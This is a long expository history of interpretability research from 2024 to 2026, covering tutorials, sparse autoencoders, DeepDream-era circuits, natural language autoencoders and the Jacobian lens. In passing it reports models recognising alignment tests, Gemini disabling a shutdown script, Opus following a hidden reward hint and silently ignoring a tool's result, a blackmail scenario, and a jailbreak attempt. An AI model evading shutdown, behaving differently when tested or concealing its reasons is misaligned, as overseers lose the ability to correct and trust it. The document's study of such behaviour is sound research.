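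Researchers can reasonably rely on taste when nobody agrees on what to measure, but taste is a poor way to check the results. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a March 2024 essay by Olah and Jermyn, proposes a test called the "signal of structure" for results that have no statistics behind them. An observation passes if it contains a pattern too complex to be noise and the pattern cannot have come from the instrument or any source other than the thing being studied. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass, and Olah and Jermyn think DeepDream's pictures and the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors do too. They argue that such findings remain notable even if the researcher picked them from hundreds of uninteresting cases.

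The team distrusts single numbers in a young field. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. In their own work, they tried a different sparsity penalty for their autoencoders, based on the tanh function, and the summary numbers looked promising. When they later read through individual features, they saw that those numbers were misleading.

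The test has two weaknesses as a rule for beginners. First, a person has to rule out every other source of a pattern, which is hard to do by eye. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that some saliency maps look highly structured only because the photograph is. A control like Anthropic's experiment with shuffled weights, in which many autoencoder features still responded to single tokens, is a better safeguard than closer inspection. Second, the test doesn't show how common a pattern is. A hand-picked structure may be real but rare, and much of the dispute about the early circuits work is over how typical its examples were.

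In a shorter piece in the April 2024 update, Tom Henighan suggests that superposition may prove wrong and still be worth using, as the caloric theory was. Scientists once used that theory to explain heat as a self-repelling fluid. It was wrong, but it accounted for many measurements, and Sadi Carnot reasoned from it to results about engines that physicists still use. The comparison is sensible advice against giving up on a theory too early. But people remember caloric because of its successes, so its history is little help in recognizing a wrong theory that will lead nowhere.

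### Neel Nanda's path

Nanda's career connects the training inside Anthropic with most of the free material outside it. According to AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, he did several internships after graduating from Cambridge, including one with the podcast's host, Daniel Filan. He then joined Anthropic, where he worked with Olah on transformer circuits. He has no doctorate and thinks pursuing one would have set his career back. By early 2023 he was working independently and producing material for people who wanted to enter the field.

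Nanda started with a paper he had helped to write. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a three-hour recording, he reads the paper and says what he thinks of each part. He calls it the coolest paper he had worked on, but also long, dense and at times confusing. He points out passages that readers undervalue or can skip, and says which results he thinks did or did not replicate. He no longer worked at Anthropic and warns that his co-authors might disagree. Colleagues normally hear such opinions in conversation, but a student with only the published paper would not have known them.

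Nanda also wrote a glossary, a list of 200 open problems, and a guide for beginners, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*. In the guide he apologizes that most of the links lead to his own work, explaining that few other people were making teaching material for the field. He shortened the advice in *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a weekend competition organized by Apart Research. He advised participants to watch his video on transformers, skim a demonstration of his TransformerLens library, copy the demonstration into an online notebook with a free graphics processor, and pick a problem from the list. A public table let people put their names beside the problems they were working on. In 2023, one person signed up to study how a model completes "Lina is a great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun, and another signed up to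 study the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit.

TransformerLens made this speed possible. This Python library loads a public language model and lets the user save or overwrite any activation. In one beginner's problem from the online collection *Exercises*, the student loads GPT-2 small, runs it on "The cat sat on the", and finds which token the final position attends to most in the first head of the first layer. This takes about six lines of code. Overwriting a saved activation, as in activation patching, takes a few more. Without such a library, the student would first have to find where the model's code computes attention.

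ARENA, a free coding course, takes students through the same material step by step, starting with a chapter in which they program a transformer like GPT-2 from scratch. By September 2025 Nanda was recommending that chapter, but he also told beginners to spend no more than a month on the basics before doing small research projects of one to five days each. One of his suggested first experiments is to steer a model toward happiness. The student has a language model write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, records the residual stream in a middle layer for each, and subtracts the averages:

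$$v = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h_i^{\text{happy}} - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h_i^{\text{sad}}.$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the stream while the model generates text should make the text happier, and another model can score it to test this.

His advice on taste differs from Olah's. He told beginners to ignore it at first, because it takes years of slow feedback to develop, and to take a problem from a paper or a mentor instead. He had noticed that novices often become confident in a research idea well before they learn to recognize a bad one. Starting with experiments and developing taste later seems better for beginners, because an experiment that fails in an afternoon corrects a mistake that an essay about taste might encourage.

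Nanda later supervised newcomers in MATS, a program that pairs trainees with researchers. He has written that people new to the field often publish at a leading conference within months. But these trainees had to compete for their places and met him every week. His own path also depended on working closely with an experienced researcher, so neither his progress nor theirs is good evidence of how far someone can get with the free material alone.

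### Engineers, forums and Neuronpedia

Other members of Olah's group wrote for people with backgrounds like their own. Nelson Elhage explained the work to software engineers on his blog, Made of Bugs, about a year after he joined Anthropic's interpretability team. He used the group's comparison of a neural network to a compiled program, which Olah developed at length in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). In April 2025, Sam Zimmerman of Anthropic said that applicants from engineering tended to need more machine learning and some experience of basic science, while academics needed practice with large shared codebases. He advised them to fix bugs in established open-source projects, where other people would review their code.

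On the forums, volunteers rewrote the material in simpler or more playful forms. One post, *Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, works through the algebra of a one-layer model. *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* borrows an idea from computer security, where people learn by breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Interpretability skills are hard to describe, but it is easy to set a puzzle that requires them and check whether someone has solved it. A good puzzle also avoids a weakness of much interpretability work, in which the person who proposes an explanation also decides whether it is right.

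Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up the features of public models, much as OpenAI Microscope once let people look up neurons. In March 2025 the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced that the code was open and that four terabytes of data were available. The site has since become the usual place to try Anthropic's methods on models that outsiders can run. In May 2026 Anthropic published HeadVis, a tool for examining attention heads, and by June 9 it was available on Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved method for reading which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The note is only three paragraphs long, but the full write-up is on LessWrong, the code is public, and the demonstration runs on Neuronpedia.

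Parts of Distill's format survived as well. Goodfire published its replication of Anthropic's circuit tracing as a web article, with full references that open in the text and notes on who contributed what. The machine-learning conference ICLR has run a blog post track since 2022, with a page layout derived from Distill's. The track also kept outside reviewers, unlike Anthropic's website.

### What people demonstrably did with the material

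In February 2024, Setpal taught *Introducing Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), two sessions for a machine-learning group at Purdue University based on Anthropic's 2021 framework and its 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders. On October 25, 2024, Anthropic posted a preliminary note on crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that work across several layers or models. GreaterWrong's *Transformer Circuits*, a list of forum posts on the subject, shows an open-source version two days later. These cases suggest that people outside Anthropic read its site closely and could act on a rough note within days.

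It is harder to show that the material brought people into the field or shaped how they think. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that perhaps 50 people worked full time on mechanistic interpretability. It employed 17 of them and had hired ten people in 2023. This growth could be due as much to companies' spending on AI as to any tutorial. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review article, described the most accessible introductions as "scattered in a blog or list format" and cited Olah's and Nanda's among them. Since there was little else to read, most people who entered the field before 2024 probably learned from those two, but nobody seems to have surveyed newcomers to check. The effect of social-media threads is even harder to judge, because people seldom cite them.

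Anthropic's writing still refers to the older work. A July 2026 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, for example, cites the Clarity team's article on multimodal neurons. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, an episode of the podcast Latent Space, the host told Emmanuel Ameisen that he had been calling the group's research "Transformer Circuits", after the website. Distill's founders had wanted roughly this kind of recognition for interactive articles, but here it went to one company's team.

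### What the informal style costs

Readers of the website rely on Anthropic to find its own errors, though outsiders sometimes help. Three days after publishing its April 2025 update, the team added a discussion of two related papers that Nanda had pointed out. Ordinary peer review might have caught the omission before publication, but might also have delayed publication by half a year. This kind of correction works well for people the team knows, but less well for a student who has found a mistake and has no one to tell.

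The more serious problem is that outsiders cannot run the models. In the same April 2025 update, Anthropic analyzed a failed jailbreak, in which a user tried to trick Claude into answering a request it should refuse by spelling out the word "bomb" letter by letter. The team wrote that no feature in its attribution graph seemed specific to making bombs, but the published examples for a few features suggested otherwise. The team had labeled those features using an internal dataset, while the published examples came from a narrower public one. On a username containing "bombay", one feature reached 115% of the highest value shown, compared with 89% on a question about how to make a bomb. Even a careful reader of the published examples would have drawn the wrong conclusion and could not have run the model to test it.

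Anthropic has reduced this problem but not removed it. In May 2025 it released a library for building attribution graphs on public models. Participants in its Fellows program, which supports researchers who are not regular staff, led the project with the group Decode Research. Some later Fellows projects also used public models. In one that Anthropic reported in June 2026, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream averaged over a whole conversation turn instead of on single tokens. They used Qwen, an open model, and a public collection of a million chats. When Claude judged which features described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse at telling one turn from nine others, at 74% against 95% for the single-token features. Anyone can repeat that comparison, but outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's claims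 about Claude itself.

Newcomers have more vocabulary to learn as time passes. Before reading the papers, they must learn terms such as "QK circuit", "skip-trigram" and "K-composition", few of which are used elsewhere in machine learning. Even common terms change. Nanda now calls a sparse autoencoder's units "latents" because researchers were using "feature" both for the unit and for the concept it is supposed to represent, which made it easy to assume that every unit has a concept. Lists of open problems also go out of date. By September 2025, Nanda was warning beginners that they often worked on questions the field had left behind, and was advising against small refinements to sparse autoencoders, including the kind he had published himself.

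In September 2025, Sharkey and colleagues added to the informal lists with a catalog of open problems, published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several universities and smaller groups. It is a safer starting point than one person's list because people with different interests had to agree on it, but it will go out of date just as fast.

Building custom interactive displays had worn out Distill's volunteers, but Olah and Jermyn maintain that interpretability can hardly do without them, because the data are too large to read any other way. Neuronpedia spreads that work over many users, since researchers can link to its pages instead of each building a site. The remaining difficulties are mostly in the methods. Michael Hanna, who studies circuits made of features, wrote in a fellowship proposal that such circuits require costly auxiliary models,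 lack standard evaluations, and are technically difficult to find.

AI systems have made the programming much cheaper. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, say that building an interpretability tool or starting on research often takes only a few dollars and a well-written prompt. There were so many results, and they were so hard to find, that the three opened a public index of tools, papers and replications, to which anyone can contribute. Distill's editors had struggled to get enough articles written, but a newcomer in 2026 can produce a polished interactive page in a day. The shortage is now of people experienced enough to judge whether the result on the page is true.

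## Why large laboratories moved away from full reverse engineering, 2025–2026

The large laboratories also found it hard to judge whether their results were true. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed a layer's activations and how few features it needed to do so. Neither measure shows whether the model uses those features. The team therefore tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task as well as a much simpler tool could.

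### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published the results in March 2025 as informal notes instead of a paper. They tried to detect from a chat model's activations whether a user wanted something harmful, even when the user had disguised the request with a jailbreak. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, and read its residual stream at layer 20.

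The simple tool was a linear probe, which calculates

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labeled prompts sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. The alternative was the same kind of classifier, but it could use only $k$ of the SAE's features:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in K} w_i f_i + b\Big),$$

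where $K$ is the chosen set of features and $f_i$ are their activations. The team expected this version to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. A probe that can use every number in $h$ may pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless prompts in its training data. A handful of meaningful features leaves less room for that.

For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test set, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. It added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned harmful texts into harmless requests by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 for validation. The decisive test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks absent from the training data and new harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms.

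The researchers scored each classifier by the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher value than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not separate even the training examples properly. With roughly five to twenty features, the SAE probes did almost as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts, but their scores fell more on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

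In another experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream. This probe could use any direction, so the limit on the number of features no longer applied. On familiar prompts, it did almost as well as a probe trained on the original stream, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent.

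The comparison was lopsided in two ways. A tool that scores 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, so the SAEs could at best draw level. The SAEs had also helped the linear probe. In an early version, the team noticed that a feature for question marks separated the two datasets very well, because only Alpaca contained questions. It removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, and the linear probe might otherwise have relied on them. That may still not be a reason to prefer SAEs, since simpler methods can find such flaws about as well, according to Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

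Smith and colleagues could not determine why the SAEs had performed worse than probes. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, only a mixture of many things that a probe can learn from labels. They had also become unsure that even an ideal SAE should outperform a probe in such a comparison.

DeepMind's team would not have changed its plans over one failed task, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results with probing, removing knowledge from models and steering. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets and found that SAE probes rarely did better, mostly where many of the labels were wrong. Anthropic, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had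 invested too much in it.

Later evidence also gives reason to distrust the usual measures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. Activations in a real model may be easier or harder to decompose than this data, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well while missing most of its true features.

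### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

In April 2025, a few weeks after DeepMind's notes, Dario Amodei published a much more hopeful essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei wanted a kind of brain scan for AI models that would probably catch a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, correct its training and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI to follow a treatment. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

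Amodei argued that testing a model's behavior is not enough, because a deceptive model would behave well in the test. He compared it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He also thought time was short, since AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He thought governments could gain time by restricting chip exports to China, and that democratic countries could then spend part of a one- or two-year lead on interpretability.

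He was optimistic because of recent progress with features and circuits, but by his own figures much work remained. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the roughly 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most 3% of the total. The company had traced only a small number of circuits, all by hand, and expected models to contain millions.

Amodei also described an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. The exercise is closer to the scan he wanted than any list of features is. But in a published game of this kind, an ordinary search of the training data by meaning also worked well, so success does not show that a team needed interpretability tools.

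Amodei and the DeepMind team both wanted to find dangerous faults in advanced models, but they disagreed over whether an ever more complete map of features and circuits was the way to do it.

### DeepMind's case for pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, announced that the team had stopped trying to completely reverse engineer networks. The team was disappointed with progress toward that goal, including its own. SAEs and related methods still left large errors, which showed no sign of going away. Features could be spread across several layers. Removal experiments were also hard to interpret because other parts of a model compensate when researchers remove one, as GPT-2's backup heads did in the indirect-object study.

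Models had also changed. They now write long passages of reasoning, call software tools and act over many steps, while the older methods mostly explain a single prediction. Google DeepMind thought networks designed to be interpretable would not become cheap enough for the most advanced models. The team also thought artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most tasks, might arrive within two to five years, and it particularly valued work that would be useful in that time.

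Its alternative begins with a goal that matters for safety. Researchers then find a proxy task, something measurable on current models that should indicate progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop new methods only if these fail.

The post's main example came from Anthropic. On the company's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behavior had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team calculated a steering vector for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate of bad behavior to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

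DeepMind chose this result because it was useful and required very little understanding of the model. But subtracting a vector can have side effects, so a researcher has to check that the model now treats the test as a real situation and is not just confused. According to the post, several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. The 8% therefore depends on the choice of vector as well as on the model.

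In another example, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behavior without looking inside it. While solving math problems in a simulated computer terminal, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that the system would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown overrode everything else, the model always complied.

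DeepMind still valued SAEs for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Two trainees, for example, found features that seemed to fire depending on whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with them made the model invent answers, or claim not to know the answer to an easy question. But when researchers already have a specific question, the post advises them to build a dataset for it. The post also describes GPT-2 small and toy networks as poor starting points, because their quirks may not occur in advanced models. Most of the best-understood circuits come from such networks.

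By then Nanda had come to consider the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

### The defense of the ambitious aim

The post described complete reverse engineering as one of several research bets and did not ask everyone to stop. Critics still thought its way of measuring progress would displace that work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability research has drawbacks that simpler methods avoid. If researchers must beat those methods on a task, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it explained anything. This second post advises researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score.

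In the online discussion of DeepMind's post, another reader asked whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be used, and doubted that they would have developed them if research had to be useful within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI.

The critics are right that a method can score well without explaining how a model works. Anthropic's steering vector changed how a model behaved in tests but didn't explain how the model recognizes a test. But working without an outside task is also risky. Researchers spent months improving how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed activations, and they learned whether the features were useful only when they tried a task from outside the field.

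DeepMind's rule is also broader than some critics assumed, because a prediction that follows from an explanation counts as a proxy task. OpenAI's circuit for closing brackets would satisfy it, since the researchers used the circuit to predict that the model would fail on long lists. OpenAI had published that work only weeks earlier, so not every large laboratory had given up on explaining circuits in full. The practical disagreement is over how long researchers should continue when their explanations do not yet allow such predictions.

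DeepMind also contrasted its approach with that of Lindsey's team, which explores a question freely, sometimes for months, and uses a measurable task only as a check at the end. DeepMind thought this worked because the team had good judgment and early access to new models, where there was still much to discover. Researchers elsewhere usually lack this access.

### Natural language autoencoders

The change was more gradual at Anthropic. Its interpretability team writes on its web page that the company increasingly applies its methods to real models. In 2026 Anthropic introduced two methods that quickly show what a model represents at a given moment, but in much less detail than an attribution graph. The company had found that trained researchers still had to interpret the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

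The first method turns an activation vector directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two language models that work as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, takes a vector $h$ from a middle-to-late layer of the model under study and writes a few paragraphs, $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and tries to recover the vector. Training minimizes the average error

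$$\|h - AR(z)\|^2,$$

where $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. An SAE must rebuild the vector from a few learned directions, while this pair must rebuild it from words.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but a plain copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer to turn each activation into a summary of the text up to the point where they recorded it, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They trained the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for text that led to a better reconstruction.

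The team reports accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always gives the average activation and 1 if it is exact. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

The objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code in which word choice or order carries the information. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and accuracy dropped only slightly. The early training on summaries and a penalty during reinforcement learning apparently kept the text readable, although its writing quality declined as training went on.

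Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one case the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. An ordinary search could also have found them, but only if someone had thought to look for them.

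In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this. The team thinks the two methods may work well together, with the new one used to find possible explanations and the slower one to test them.

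The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the output. They repeated the earlier experiment on rhyme with a couplet that Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, gave both versions to the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But this worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

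In a further experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but hid a line in the instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, and it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not name any number, so this result is harder to dismiss as planting a word.

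The main weakness is that the verbalizer often makes false statements, and these did not become rarer with training. For a text about Korean history, it named a historical source that the text did not mention. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighboring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this only for claims about the text, because claims about the model's intentions cannot be checked directly.

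The researchers tried to get around this when they studied whether a model recognizes a test without saying so in writing. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the explanations described the scenario as constructed. Across many transcripts, such descriptions appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made a test more realistic. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from everyday programming work triggered the measure, and both were conversations about designing tests.

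These comparisons are good evidence that the measure tracks something related to test awareness, but weaker evidence about any single transcript. As *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out, the method does not show which part of an activation led to which sentence. The explanation also comes from a copy of the model under study, and Olah had objected to this kind of reliance on AI systems in 2023.

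### The Jacobian lens

The second method needs no additional language model. It also starts with the residual stream and asks which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure this with a Jacobian, a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For layer $\ell$ they calculate

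$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change in the stream at position $t$ on the last layer's stream at that position and every later one, $t'$. The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's own unembedding gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

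Suppose the stream has only two numbers. In the last layer, the first stands for "spider" and the second for "ant", but the later layers on average exchange the two. Then

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and a middle-layer activation of (0.2, 3) becomes (3, 0.2), which means "spider". An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the middle layer and would read the same activation as "ant". In practice the two methods agree closely in the last few layers and diverge in earlier ones.

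On a single prompt, the Jacobian mostly shows what an activation does there, while averaging across prompts shows what the activation tends to make the model say in general. The result is one direction per word in each layer, and only about 25 of these are meaningfully active at a time. The paper defines the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

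Words in the J-space often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the list in turn, then the answer, 49. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" was the top word across a range of layers.

To test whether such words matter to the answer, the team exchanged one for another inside the model. If $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and $c$ holds the activation's amounts along them, the new activation is

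$$h' = h + V(\tilde c - c),$$

where $\tilde c$ is $c$ with its two entries exchanged. If the two directions are the first two coordinates, (5, 1, 7) becomes (1, 5, 7), and nothing else changes. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

Anthropic had done something similar in 2025 when it replaced features for Texas with features for California. The new experiment is more systematic, with 50 prompts that required an unstated middle step. The exchange produced the answer that matched the new word in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the middle step took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers. This suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number, and that the effect does not arise just because the direction for "spider" contains some of the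 answer "8".

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues also propose that the J-space plays a role in a language model similar to that of the shared space in global workspace theory, a theory of the brain. The theory holds that many specialized processes run in parallel without our awareness, while a small amount of information enters a shared space that all of them can use. The paper gives the example of someone who can describe a plan to go shopping, but not how their brain adjusts their posture.

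The researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words, so its effect on what the model reports is hardly surprising. Their better evidence comes from comparing it with what lies outside it. They split the vector for a concept, such as a particular sport, into a part inside the J-space and a remainder with about 93% of the variance. They rescaled the two parts to the same size and swapped each for the corresponding part of another concept's vector. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part and in 5% when they swapped the remainder.

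They also showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence the researchers had inserted. The language was available to the model for all these tasks, but only some of them depended on the J-space. The comparison with conscious and automatic processing therefore has experimental support, though the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

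They also list differences from the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and a single pass runs in one direction, without the feedback loops the brain theory relies on. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from experts the company invited, two of whom had helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. This process resembles Distill's invited discussions more than anonymous peer review.

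The lens leaves much unexplained. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the paper tests extensions for longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. When the team swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, the model's top answer matched the swap in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Number swaps did badly, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

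Much of the routine processing seems to happen outside the J-space, which holds less than 10% of the variance. The method also does not show which attention heads and neurons put "spider" into the stream or how later ones turn it into 8. The Clarity team had tried to explain steps like these for curves by studying the weights. Researchers can use a word list to find where in the model to look for such an explanation.

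### Safety work and basic science at Anthropic

The lens was useful for safety work almost immediately. In Anthropic's alignment tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space when the model seemed to recognize a test, and removing them sometimes exposed harmful behavior. In a model Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

These cases explain why a laboratory might want to read activations even when simpler methods exist. DeepMind understood Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading what the model had written about it. This method works only if the model writes down its real reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that developers mainly detect test awareness when a model mentions it, and Opus 4.6 did not mention it in the blackmail test. If models come to write down less of what influences them, this method will miss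 more, and reading internal states will become more important.

Anthropic continued its basic research alongside this. Most of the workspace paper is about how models are organized, with a smaller part on safety applications. In a May 2026 note, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether steering with it will change the model's behavior. Connections had also been central to the work at OpenAI, but the question in this note starts from the behavior that researchers want to change.

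Amodei had set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, less than six months after the workspace paper appeared in July 2026. Anthropic's new methods had already helped researchers find faulty training data and cases where a model recognized a test without saying so. But the verbalizer still produced false statements at a substantial rate, and the lens could show only concepts with a single-token name, so researchers had to use other means to confirm what either method suggested.

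## Nick Cammarata's re-examination of the early evidence, 2026

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they believed that a network's neurons were too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, a former member of the Clarity team, argued that this belief rested on a misreading of the team's own results. He had co-written *Zoom In*, sorted image patches by hand for the curve detectors, and started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 explained neurons. He had since moved to Goodfire, which published his essay on October 15, 2026.

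In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata calls his thesis a working hypothesis. He contrasts two ways a neuron can come to respond to several things. In generalization, the network groups things because it treats them as similar. In superposition, it packs unrelated things into the same neurons because they rarely occur together. Under superposition, one of a neuron's meanings tells researchers almost nothing about the others, so a second model has to unpack the network before they can study it. If generalization explains nearly all the mixtures, researchers can return to the Clarity team's original method of studying the neurons and weights directly.

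### The car circuit and the V-shaped neuron

*Zoom In* traced one example of superposition, in which a car detector in InceptionV1 connects to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. The team thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later layers to recover.

Recovering it takes a particular kind of neuron. Suppose a car of strength 1 adds 0.5 to each of four dog neurons, while a dog feature of strength 1 adds 1 to only one of them. A later neuron that sums all four and has a bias of −1.5 gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for the car and fires. For the dog feature it gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and ReLU sets this to zero. That later neuron detects cars although none of its inputs is a car neuron. (The numbers are made up.)

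According to Cammarata, no neuron in InceptionV1 uses the combination in this way. The circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019 was the only one the team showed and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. He now regards the connections as ordinary composition, in which later neurons build on whatever earlier neurons are useful.

Another of Cammarata's observations may explain why a car detector is useful to neurons that respond to dogs. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. A neuron that detects objects facing the viewer at a certain angle would need input from both car and dog detectors.

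Since InceptionV1's weights are public, other researchers can check whether any neuron reads the combination. If Cammarata is right, the 2020 claim would lose its only worked example, although neural networks could still use superposition.

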